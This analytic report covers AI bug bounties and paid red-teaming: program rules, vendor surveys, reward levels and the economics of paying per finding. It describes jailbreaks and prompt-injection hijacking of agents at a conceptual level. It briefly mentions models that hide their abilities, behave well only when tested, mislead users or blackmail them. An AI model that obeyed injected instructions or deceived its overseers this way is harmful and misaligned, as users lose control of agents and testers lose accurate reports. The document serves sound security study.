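# Bug Bounties and Paid Red-Teaming for Finding Flaws in AI Models

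## What a bug bounty is and what counts as a flaw in an AI model

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw in a product. Software companies have offered bounties since the 1990s, mostly for security holes. In the 2020s, companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, began offering them too. These companies now also pay people to look for ways past their models' safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should stop a model from, for example, helping someone make a chemical weapon. Besides bounties, developers offer contest prizes and hire outside experts for red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws.

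The browser maker Netscape ran an early bounty, which its spokesperson believed was the first contest of its kind. According to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), the company offered $1,000 for each severe security bug in test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser, and merchandise for lesser ones. Only the first person to report a bug could win, and Netscape decided which bugs were significant. The Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser, announced a similar scheme that paid $500 for each critical bug in *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004). A software company and a wealthy entrepreneur provided the initial funding, but Mozilla's staff judged the bugs.

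Google and Meta publicized bug bounties widely in the early 2010s, as Plantin and Hurel (2025) recount in *The platformization of cybersecurity*. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd then built platforms that ran bounty programs for client companies and brought them researchers. The US Department of Defense made the practice respectable in 2016 with an event called "Hack the Pentagon".

### From report to payment, fix and disclosure

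Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 people who managed software bounties at ten organizations. They found some interviewees through customer testimonials on the bounty platforms' websites, so the sample may lean toward satisfied clients. The interviews are still a good guide to the order of events in a bounty program and to who makes each decision.

Before accepting reports, the company sets the scope, meaning the systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for. The platform advises, but the company makes the final decision. The company also chooses between a public program, which anyone can join, and a private one, which only invited researchers can see.

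A researcher then picks a target, finds a possible flaw and submits a report. The company decides what the report must contain, and requirements for AI systems vary widely. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model's version and how the person accessed it, whether through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

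The next step is triage, a first review to decide whether a report is valid, new and serious. Many reports fail it. The managers whom Plantin and Hurel interviewed complained of "noise", which included reports outside the scope, raw output from automated scanners, and duplicates of earlier reports. Clients can pay the platform to triage reports for them. The platform's triager then also assigns the severity rating, often on a standard numerical scale, and the rating usually sets the payment. This means the client is paying for the services of the person whose decision most affects the researcher's income. Other companies triage reports themselves. OpenAI's own bounty teams, for example, triage reports to the safety program that OpenAI (2026) opened in March.

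The program's manager approves the payment and has some discretion over it. Some managers add a bonus for an unusually clear report, or pay for an out-of-scope flaw because their security team wants to know about it. One manager sometimes rewards the effort behind a duplicate report. Discretion can also work against the researcher. OpenAI's policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities makes bounty rewards "subject to our published rules and discretion".

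Payment does not guarantee a fix. The manager has to find the team that owns the faulty product and persuade it to act. One manager reported an unprotected internal document and was told this did not matter because "people don't have the link". Another had to fight to get the company's developers to accept a 90-day deadline.

Disclosure is the last step, and the two sides bargain over its timing. Researchers depend on their reputations and want to publish soon, while companies want time to fix the flaw and warn customers. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Researchers in private programs have most likely signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they found. Those in public programs usually have more freedom to publish, and they know it gives them leverage. One manager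 often receives reports that open with a planned publication date. Apart from that threat, researchers control little beyond what they attack and whether they report it.

### Four ways to buy outside testing

Unlike bounty hunters, a company's own red team earns a salary whether or not it finds flaws. It can test systems that nobody outside the company has seen, and its employer can assign it tedious work that a bounty hunter would skip. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI red teams existed mostly inside large companies and government laboratories. The drawback of an internal team is its familiarity with the system, because people who did not build a system often find it easier to think like its attackers.

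An open bounty lets anyone take part and pays for each accepted finding, not for hours worked. The company gets many more people searching than it could employ, and those who find nothing go unpaid. Ellis and Stevens interviewed bounty hunters for *Bounty Everything* and described them as gig workers, with the insecurity that the term implies.

In a private program, the company invites or approves the participants but still pays per finding. It can therefore show them unreleased safeguards, as it would its own staff, without paying them wages. Some managers reward productive researchers by moving them from the public program to the private one, which typically pays better.

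A prize contest has a fixed target, a closing date and limited prize money. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) worked like a contest despite its name. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get past the model's safeguards on ten biological and chemical questions with a single prompt. Anyone who did so later could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, whereas a salaried tester would earn the usual wage for confirming a colleague's result. The program was also private, since people had to apply to enter, so the labels overlap in practice. Contests make outside judging easier to arrange. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, according to the trade publication Professional Security.

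A contracted red-teaming network is the arrangement closest to employment. A developer keeps a list of outside experts, perhaps in biology or law, and hires them by the hour or by the project. Because the fee does not depend on success, an expert can spend three days testing a safeguard, report that they could not break it, and still get paid. A bounty hunter with the same result would get nothing and would probably not write it up. The expert still has less job security than an employee, since the developer chooses whom to hire each time.

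### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most paid testing of AI models looks for jailbreaks or universal jailbreaks. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels and has trained it never to name the murderer. A way of prompting the chatbot that makes it name the murderer is a jailbreak. If the same technique works for every novel in the catalogue, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning that it defeats the safeguards across a whole range of forbidden requests. A bounty has to specify how many requests the technique must work on. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, an announcement from August 2024, counts a jailbreak as universal if it gets the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions.

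Prompt injection works on AI agents, which are models that can act for their users. For example, a user might ask an agent to order a novel from an online shop. Somebody has hidden an instruction on the shop's page for agents to add a cookbook to the basket, and the agent adds it. The user is the victim here, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

### How a model's flaws differ from software bugs

A conventional software bug usually sits in instructions that a person wrote, and the same steps under the same conditions trigger it each time. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that attacks on AI exploit patterns a system learned from data. Their results can vary between tries because models pick words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this variation by giving models the same prompts repeatedly and changing only the random seed,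 the number that starts the random process. With the randomness setting at zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal on some runs and compliance on others. At a setting of one, the share rose to between 12% and 24%. Grading errors caused part of this variation, including at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 at the zero setting. Even so, someone checking a reported jailbreak learns little from a single refusal.

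Reports therefore need a different kind of evidence. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends that testers record the model version, the settings, the number of trials and how often the attack succeeded. Developers can also require a minimum success rate. OpenAI's 2026 program, for example, pays for prompt injections only if they work at least 50% of the time.

A threshold makes the number of tries important. Suppose a triager makes ten independent tries and an attack needs five successes to pass. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail about 17% of the time. A flaw with a low success rate can still be harmful, because someone who repeats an attack 20 times, with a one-in-ten chance each time, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, *Rethinking Penetration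 Testing* proposes that severity reflect both how often an attack works and how much damage it does.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the old attack now fails, but a chatbot that names the murderer has no faulty line to correct. The publisher can retrain it, but that costs money, and the publisher won't know exactly what else will change. Or it can add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the forbidden ones. A classifier strict enough to catch every leaked ending may also block a reader who only wants to know how the story begins. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research center, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix the flaw only partly and cost money or reduce performance.

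Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more hopeful. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. The two views are compatible because blocking one known technique is easier than removing the weakness that let it work. A developer may therefore fix every jailbreak it hears about and still be vulnerable to new ones.

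In software security, the core test for harm is fairly stable. It is whether someone could read, alter or disable something without permission. For AI, Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition covers accidents as well as attacks, but it makes a flaw depend on somebody's policy. If the publisher decides that readers may hear the endings of novels more than a century old, getting the model to reveal those endings is no longer a jailbreak. The severity of a real jailbreak also depends on where the model is used. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute consider it an open research question how to judge severity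 without knowing where a model will be used.

### From a proposal to jailbreak bounties, 2018 to 2024

Researchers saw several of these difficulties before any large developer offered a bounty for jailbreaks. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether AI vendors should pay for reports of AI-specific exploits, and whether governments, charities or philanthropists could pay where vendors would not or could not, as with free software that no company sells. Their examples of flaws were images that fool a classifier and tampered training data, and did not involve chatbots. They also asked what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system, a question that still has no neat answer.

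Two years later, many of the same people recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) that developers try out "bias and safety bounties". They argued that outsiders had too little incentive and no formal process for reporting such problems, so journalists and civil society groups had done much of the work of exposing bias. They cautioned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance, and that badly specified bounties could draw talent into the wrong work. They also suggested that a company might sensibly pay for a flaw it could not yet fix, because accurate warnings are useful to users. Twitter tried a version in July 2021, with bounties for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Avin and colleagues cited that trial the same year, and added that developers who offer bounties still have a duty to look for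 flaws before release.

In April 2023, OpenAI launched its first bug bounty, which paid $200 to $20,000 for conventional security holes in the company's services but excluded jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2023). According to the program's rules, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". People could report these issues through a separate form, without reward. The rules also barred participants from publicly disclosing the vulnerabilities they submitted.

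Sixteen months later, in August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for the kind of flaw OpenAI had ruled out, specifically a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic already ran an invite-only program with HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. The new offer partly met OpenAI's objection by using a set list of questions, so that a judge could decide whether a jailbreak had worked. Participants tested a new safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so the company could still change the system before the public depended on it.

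*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability. The British agencies were more supportive in 2025, though they warned that triage could be costly and that having a program does not by itself make a model safer. Anthropic's example suggests that a developer can make a jailbreak bounty workable by limiting it to a few harms, a fixed test and a chosen group of people. Whether those limits are worth accepting depends on what people find when they are paid only for findings, what they miss because nobody pays for it, who judges the results when the developer owes the money, and who may discuss them afterwards.

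## What the published rules of AI bounties pay for and exclude

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty is unusual. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the published policies of 264 AI vendors and found that few say they accept reports of jailbreaks, and more than a third have no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. The companies that invite reports of AI flaws mostly want ones that resemble conventional security holes, such as a trick that lets one customer read another's files.

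### A survey of 264 AI vendors

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh took their sample from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner. The lists cover nine kinds of AI product, including large models, coding assistants and data-science platforms. They excluded companies that only put another firm's chatbot on their website. To find each vendor's policy, they checked the bounty platforms, search engines and the vendor's own site. Their data end in August 2025.

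Ninety-six vendors (36%) had no reporting channel that could be found. Another 21 gave only a contact address, and about 16% had a fuller policy but paid nothing. Roughly 40% offered bounties, but only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws anywhere in their policies. Among companies that make large models, the share was 48%.

The researchers split the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of them independently sorted the same 100 randomly chosen units. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One researcher then sorted the rest. They counted 140 places where a vendor put a kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The paper's percentages differ slightly between its summary and its body, so the table below uses its counts.

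| Kind of flaw | Times named | Times in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 9 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 7 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) | 7 | 1 |

These numbers are small, and a travel website counts as much as Google, but the pattern is clear. When vendors defined a flaw by the security goal it breached, such as keeping customers' data private, they accepted it 29 times out of 32. They were much less willing to accept flaws in what a model writes.

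The wording of a report can matter as much as the flaw. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an AI agent email a customer's address book to a stranger. A vendor that excludes prompt injection might still pay for a leak of customer data, so a sensible researcher would focus the report on the leak.

Only 33 programs published what they would pay for AI flaws. Twenty of them used the same price scale for AI flaws as for other bugs. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one.

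Vendors have added AI flaws to the scope of their rules more often than they have excluded them. Of the 205 AI-related changes in the Edinburgh data from December 2018 to 2025, 38% added something to the scope and 19% removed something. The earliest mention of AI in the data was an exclusion by the travel site Tripadvisor. OpenAI, for example, was one of eight vendors that sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel, but it began paying for some of them seven months after the data end.

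### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks and false answers

The most common reason for an exclusion, which eight vendors gave, was that the reporter could not show enough harm. The project-management company Asana, for instance, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven vendors considered the behavior normal for a language model. Five objected that such flaws do not reproduce reliably, four thought the risk was low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

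Google gave two reasons for rejecting jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason holds when someone gets a chatbot to swear at them, but not when someone gets instructions for a weapon, because the potential victims are not in the session. The second may well be true, but it concerns how hard jailbreaks are to fix rather than the harm they can do. A company can still learn something useful from a flaw it cannot remove, as the researchers who proposed safety bounties in 2020 pointed out.

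Amazon treated hallucinations as a matter of "responsible AI usage" with no clear security impact it could verify. A model makes so many false statements that a company offering a bounty for each one would soon be paying people for ordinary use of its product.

Piao and colleagues compare AI developers with makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody expects to keep their software from correcting the spelling in abusive letters. They suggest that AI may be new in that people expect companies to prevent more kinds of harm. The comparison is weaker for chatbots, because they can write the abusive letters themselves.

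### Do the rules match the harms that people report?

Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on press reports. It held 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024, about 320 of which involved vendors in the sample.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of those incidents, but 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which accounted for less than 10% of incidents. OpenAI, which figured in about a quarter of the misinformation cases, considered such problems "strictly out of scope".

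The mismatch is real, but it is easy to read too much into it, because journalists write about a chatbot that insults people, whereas a company can fix a security hole without anyone outside hearing of it. The counts also ignore severity. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for biological jailbreaks to prevent a catastrophe, and the absence of such a catastrophe from the database doesn't mean the effort is unnecessary. Still, the comparison shows that bounties are a poor channel for the public's most common complaints. The researchers recommend that vendors track these complaints and share the data with outsiders, but they don't ask vendors to pay for them.

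### Current terms at the largest developers

The table below gives the latest terms for seven programs. The terms for Anthropic and Google come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. Meta's come mainly from *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Microsoft's and Amazon's come from the Edinburgh survey. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in that survey, so its row is the most likely to be out of date.

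| Program | Terms as of | What it accepts | What it excludes or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Agents that attackers hijack or that act harmfully, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account restrictions; up to $7,500 | Excludes jailbreaks; a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on a fixed set of biological questions; $50,000 | Approved participants only, under an NDA |
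| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | June 2026 | New jailbreaks that work across a fixed set of harmful biological questions; up to $35,000 | Approved participants with relevant experience only, under an NDA |
| Google | June 2026 | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of model parameters; up to $20,000 | Excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations |
| Microsoft | August 2025 | AI flaws, graded on a separate severity scale | An adversarial input must have a deterministic effect |
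| Meta | July 2025 | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | Excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently |
| Amazon | August 2025 | AI flaws, under its general reporting rules | Excludes problems without a clear security impact |

OpenAI's safety program protects the company as well as its users. For example, it covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways of evading a ban. The program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may make an exception, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These conditions are a softer version of the company's 2023 objection to paying for model safety issues. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher can earn the top reward of $7,500 only by reporting a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and recommending clear fixes.

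Google's terms seem to have moved toward describing outcomes. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute summarized them mostly by type of attack, such as "prompt attacks" and "adversarial perturbation". The list in the June 2026 critique mostly describes what happens to the victim. For example, an attacker might send a calendar invitation that makes the victim's AI assistant do something the victim never asked for. Describing outcomes should make it easier for researchers to tell whether a finding qualifies, since the consequence is usually clearer than the technique.

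OpenAI runs its jailbreak bounties separately. OpenAI (2025) announced the first in July 2025 for its ChatGPT agent, offering $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The GPT-5 contest that August kept both prizes. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the test to five biological questions and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. That July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

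OpenAI has made the prize larger, and also easier to win because a prompt has to get answers to five questions instead of ten, unless the five are harder. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting an answer to each question, and the results are independent, it would get answers to all ten in a single run about 11% of the time, and to all five about 33% of the time.

Anthropic has raised its maximum bounty while narrowing what it covers. Its August 2024 program offered up to $15,000 and covered both weapons and cyberattacks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 terms offer up to $35,000 for biological questions alone.

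### How safety rewards compare with security rewards

OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws than for findings in its general safety program. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced in March 2025 that the maximum for an exceptional security finding would rise to $100,000. In November 2026, OpenAI increased most of its other security rewards, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000, four times the top safety reward. An exceptional finding can earn $172,000, about 23 times the top safety reward, with bonuses that depend partly on the quality of the report and the researcher's record.

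These maximums are for different achievements, so the ratios are only a rough guide to what OpenAI values. A flaw that exposes millions of accounts may well deserve a larger reward than one that tricks an agent into a bad purchase. The Bio Bounty, which covers one kind of safety failure, also offers $50,000, more than the usual maximum for a critical security flaw. Still, a researcher deciding what to work on has much less financial incentive to look for an agent that harms its user than for a flaw in the login system.

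### Flaws that no rule clearly covers

The clearest gap in these rules is rare failures. OpenAI's 50% rule applies to prompt injection, where an attacker can often reach many victims with little extra effort. If 50,000 agents read a web page with a hidden instruction that works 2% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them, yet the flaw falls far short of the 50% threshold. Microsoft's requirement of a deterministic effect and Meta's requirement of consistent reproduction also make it harder for rare failures to qualify.

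OpenAI's program rules, as quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, make an exception for "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", but the researcher must prove that the result was not a fluke. A researcher cannot know before doing the work whether a hijacking that works 2% of the time would qualify under this clause or fail under the 50% rule in the launch announcement.

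Slow or cumulative harm is harder to fit into a bounty. For example, a chatbot might encourage a lonely user, over several months, to stop seeing friends. Each reply may look harmless or even kind, so there is no single transcript for a triager to check and no way to reproduce the result quickly. In the Bio Bounty, by contrast, the winning prompt must work from a clean chat.

Other flaws appear only when someone compares many conversations. A chatbot might give slightly worse mortgage advice to people with foreign-sounding names, even though any one answer could be defensible. To demonstrate the bias, a researcher would have to run thousands of conversations and analyze them statistically, with no assurance of payment. None of the terms in the table mention bias. A bounty can include it, as the travel company Skyscanner shows by giving researchers a sample query for "AI Bias Testing", but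 none of the largest developers seems to have followed Twitter's 2021 trial.

Published bounty rules also mostly leave out deception by the model itself. OpenAI's safety program covers agents that act in ways that mislead the user, but the published terms offer no reward for evidence that a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, or that it hides its abilities. A company could still study these problems internally or hire a contractor, but an outsider who finds such behavior cannot count on a stated reward.

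OpenAI's general clauses could cover some of these cases. The company accepts reports of "potentially harmful" agent actions that are not on its list if they show plausible and material harm. But someone who is paid only for findings will be reluctant to spend weeks on a flaw when the company has discretion over whether it qualifies.

### The case for narrow rules

Developers have good reason to keep their programs small, because someone has to read every report. The reviewer of a biological jailbreak must also know enough biology to judge whether the model's answer would help an attacker. Anthropic made its 2025 program invite-only so that it could respond to submissions "with timely feedback".

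A fixed list of questions also protects participants, because they know what they have to achieve and can stop once they have done it. If a company promised to pay for anything "harmful", it would have to argue over each case with people who had already done the work. If reviewers' time is scarce, it also makes sense for them to review reports about mass-casualty weapons before reports about rude chatbots.

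*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the programs are nonetheless "too narrow in scope and ambition". It says developers should pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and is not simply the user's fault. At a minimum, this would include serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, agents that leak private data, and models that scheme against their users, such as by blackmailing them. The post also calls for larger top rewards and for public programs wherever possible. It suggests that, to save reviewers' time, language models could grade submissions and newcomers could prove themselves in a test environment before joining a private program.

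The critique is strongest on the choice of harms. Anthropic's current jailbreak bounty covers only biology, which is odd if developers are targeting the worst dangers. According to the post, Anthropic delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model because of what internal tests showed about its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company itself therefore judges cyberattacks to be among the worst dangers, and its bounty covered them in 2024. Anthropic may test for them in other ways, but a focus on the worst dangers does not explain why it left them out of this bounty.

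The post is less convincing on reproducibility. Its author calls the 50% threshold "far too high" and would consider paying for a flaw that worked only once, because a terrorist group needs only one successful jailbreak. That is a fair point about weapons, but the 50% rule applies to hijacked agents, and weapons jailbreaks fall under the Bio Bounty. Paying for single successes would also reward persistence more than skill. If a model fails once in 10,000 tries, someone who automates 20,000 tries has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure, without learning anything about its cause. A better objection is that the rule ignores the number of victims. OpenAI could address this by grading flaws on both success rate and damage, as *Rethinking Penetration Testing* proposes.

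The author complains that OpenAI's standard for unlisted flaws is vague, but the proposed scope, "substantial harm" that is not the user's fault, would be just as hard to apply. A developer could widen its program without that vagueness by adding more fixed tests, perhaps one for cyberattacks and another for agents that mislead their users. The developer would still need more reviewers, and nobody outside the companies knows how many reviewers they have.

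OpenAI has since addressed some of the post's complaints about the Bio Bounty, which paid $25,000, ran for about three months and covered a single model. The July 2026 version pays $50,000, has no closing date and will move to new models as OpenAI releases them. It still requires an application and an NDA.

### Offers and actual payments

A bounty's maximum reward is a poor guide to what a typical participant earns. OpenAI's 2023 security bounty advertised up to $20,000. According to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023), researchers found 14 flaws within a day of its launch, and the average payment was $1,287.50. Such a gap is unsurprising because most bugs are minor.

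The June 2026 critique gives much lower figures for OpenAI's safety program, reporting six rewarded flaws since July 2025 and an average payment of $250, the minimum, over the previous three months. But OpenAI says the public program opened on March 25, 2026. The author may have confused it with the ChatGPT agent contest, which opened in July 2025, or the listing may have existed before the public launch.

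Six rewards would suggest a nearly dormant program if it had been open for eleven months, but a slow, unremarkable start if it had been open for less than three. If it opened in March, the three-month average covers almost all the time it had been open, and OpenAI would have paid about $1,500 in total, less than a quarter of what it advertised for one serious flaw. The launch announcement gives no payment figures that could confirm this, and six payments are too few to support firm conclusions in any case.

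The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Other possible explanations are that few people knew about the program or that OpenAI interpreted its rules strictly to save money. The low total is consistent with all three explanations, which have very different implications for safety. Choosing between them would require knowing how many people looked, how many reports they sent and why OpenAI rejected the ones it did.

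Published rules can also make a company look less receptive than it is. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code through its agent. Piao and colleagues counted 115 vendors whose policies also omitted AI flaws, and some may well accept reports of them. Ten vendors in the sample ran private programs whose scope only invited researchers could see.

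## Economic theory of paying per finding

A bounty's rules set out what a company will pay for, but researchers will search only if they expect it to be worth their time. Economists have modeled that choice since the early 2000s, mostly with software in mind, so some of their assumptions fit AI badly. The basic logic still applies, though, and helps explain which flaws a bounty is likely to miss.

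### When a search is worth the time

Someone who earns money only from findings should search for flaws if the expected payment is worth more than whatever else they could earn or do in that time. The expected payment is the reward multiplied by the chance that they find a flaw and the company accepts the report.

Suppose a developer offers $25,000 to the first person who finds a universal jailbreak, and 100 hours of work give a skilled searcher a 10% chance of success. If only one person is searching, their expected payment is $2,500, or $25 an hour. That makes the work worthwhile for a student who could otherwise earn $15 an hour, but not for a consultant who charges $150.

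If the company wrongly rejects one valid report in five, the expected pay falls to $20 an hour. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) makes the same adjustment for severe flaws that a company downgrades. It concludes that such a company may need higher rewards or clearer criteria, although each downgrade saves it money at the time.

These figures are averages, and nine out of ten lone searchers would earn nothing for their 100 hours. In most of the economic models, people are indifferent to that risk, which is doubtful for anyone who depends on the income. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study of Google's programs, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) note that earnings vary with skill, luck and whether there is a bug to find.

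A bounty program pays nothing for a flaw outside its scope, however serious. Suppose the same 100 hours would give the searcher a 50% chance of showing that the model hides its abilities from testers. If no bounty covers that flaw, the expected pay is zero, and a searcher who needs the money will look for the jailbreak instead. Some people will study the unpaid flaw anyway, out of curiosity or concern, or for their reputation. Gal-Or and colleagues account for reputation by adding its value to the cash reward.

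### Rivals and duplicates

Now suppose ten equally good searchers enter the contest and work independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Only one can win, so each has a 6.5% chance of the prize, and the expected pay falls from $25 to about $16 an hour. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) gives the general formula. If each of n searchers succeeds with probability q, each one's chance of winning is (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)/n.

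If the developer doubles the prize to $50,000 and nobody else joins, the ten searchers can expect about $33 an hour, which should attract others. If there are plenty of equally skilled people who value their time at $16 an hour, ten will search for the smaller prize and 29 for the larger one. The chance that someone finds the jailbreak rises from 65% to 95%, while the total hours spent nearly triple. Real searchers differ in skill and in what else they could be doing, so the true response has to be measured from payment records. Wang and colleagues found that Google received more high-value bugs after it raised its rewards.

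The larger crowd also produces more duplicates. With ten searchers, about a third of those who find the jailbreak get nothing because someone else reported it first, and with 29 the share rises to about two thirds. The developer could pay every finder in full, which would restore the expected pay to $25 an hour regardless of the number of rivals. With ten searchers, this would raise the developer's expected bill from about $16,300 to $25,000. It would also tempt a finder to pass the jailbreak to friends so they could all claim it. But genuine duplicates are useful evidence, because a jailbreak that five people find independently is probably within reach of attackers too.

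Inviting more people can make it less likely that anyone finds a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is $25,000, a search costs each person about $15,000 in time, and anyone who searches is certain to succeed. A single invitee will search. If there are two and both search, each expects only $12,500, which is less than the cost. In equilibrium, each searches with a probability of about 80%, so there is a 4% chance that neither does. With three invitees, the chance that nobody searches rises to about 14%. *Crowdsearch* proves that inviting more people can also have this effect when people have different costs and know only their own.

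This argument for small private programs is weaker when nobody knows in advance who will have the right idea. In the earlier example, where each searcher had only a 10% chance of success, adding searchers made a find much more likely.

The assumption least likely to hold for AI is that searchers succeed or fail independently. Chatbot testers often read about the same published techniques and may use the same AI tools to generate attacks. In the extreme case that all ten searchers try the same things, the group has the same 10% chance of success as one person. Each searcher then has a 1% chance of winning the prize, or an expected $2.50 an hour. A developer would get more from ten testers with different backgrounds than from ten who all search the way its best tester does.

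### Paying for what is easy to count

Incentives also affect how researchers divide their time once they have started. A developer wants to know that a jailbreak exists, why it works, and how common the failure is. But working jailbreaks are much easier to count than good explanations, so bounties mostly pay for jailbreaks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strongly rewarding the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. Economists call this the multitask problem. It helps explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to incentives.

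Gal-Or and colleagues include a version of the problem in their bounty model. If an expert puts effort *a* into severe flaws and effort *b* into minor ones, the total cost is *ca*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *ab*, where *c* is greater than 1 and reflects how hard severe flaws are to find. The last term means that more effort on one task makes the other more costly, because time and attention are limited.

The same formula can describe a researcher who divides effort between finding jailbreaks and explaining them. Suppose c is 2 and each unit of explaining is worth 3 to the researcher in satisfaction and reputation. If each unit of searching earns 4, the best choice is one unit of searching and two of explaining. If the reward rises to 6, the best choice is three units of searching and none of explaining. Total effort stays the same, but all of it now goes to searching. The real numbers could be different,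 but a developer that raises its bounty may find that the rest of the report gets worse.

Several AI bounty rules fail to reward useful evidence. For example, OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least 50% of the time, which gives a researcher little reason to find out whether the true rate is 55% or 95%. Bounties also pay nothing for failed attacks, even though 300 serious failed attempts would be good evidence that a safeguard is strong. Paying for each failed attack would be no better, because people could submit thousands of feeble ones.

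Hourly pay avoids this distortion, which is a good reason to use contractors for mapping and diagnosis. However, the developer then has to judge whether they are working hard. A bonus for report quality is a compromise, but someone still has to judge the quality.

The multitask argument depends on the assumption that recording work takes effort away from searching. This may be less true of testing AI models than of most jobs. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log every failed attack, and a tester who uses AI agents can have them record each attempt. The logs won't necessarily show what the tester was trying to do or why a promising approach failed, so explanations are likely to remain scarcer than logs.

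### Markets and auctions for flaws

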